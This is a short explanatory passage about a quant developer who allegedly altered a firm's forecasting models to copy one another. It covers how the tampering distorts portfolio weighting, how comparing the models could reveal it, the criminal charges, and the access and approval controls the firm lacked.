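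Copying a forecast from one model to others can harm investors even if the forecast is good. Suppose a firm gives ten models equal weight, and someone alters four of them to copy a fifth. That forecast then has half the total weight instead of a tenth, so the firm makes much larger bets on it than it intended. The firm could detect the change by comparing the models with each other, since five of them would suddenly make almost identical forecasts. Checking each model's forecasts against outcomes wouldn't reveal it, because a copy is as accurate as the original.

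Prosecutors also brought criminal charges. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* reported that none of the allegations had been proven and that Wu was still at large. In a December 2023 court filing, Wu had blamed the losses on "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. On either account, the firm needed restricted access to the parameters, a second person's approval for each change and a record of who made it.
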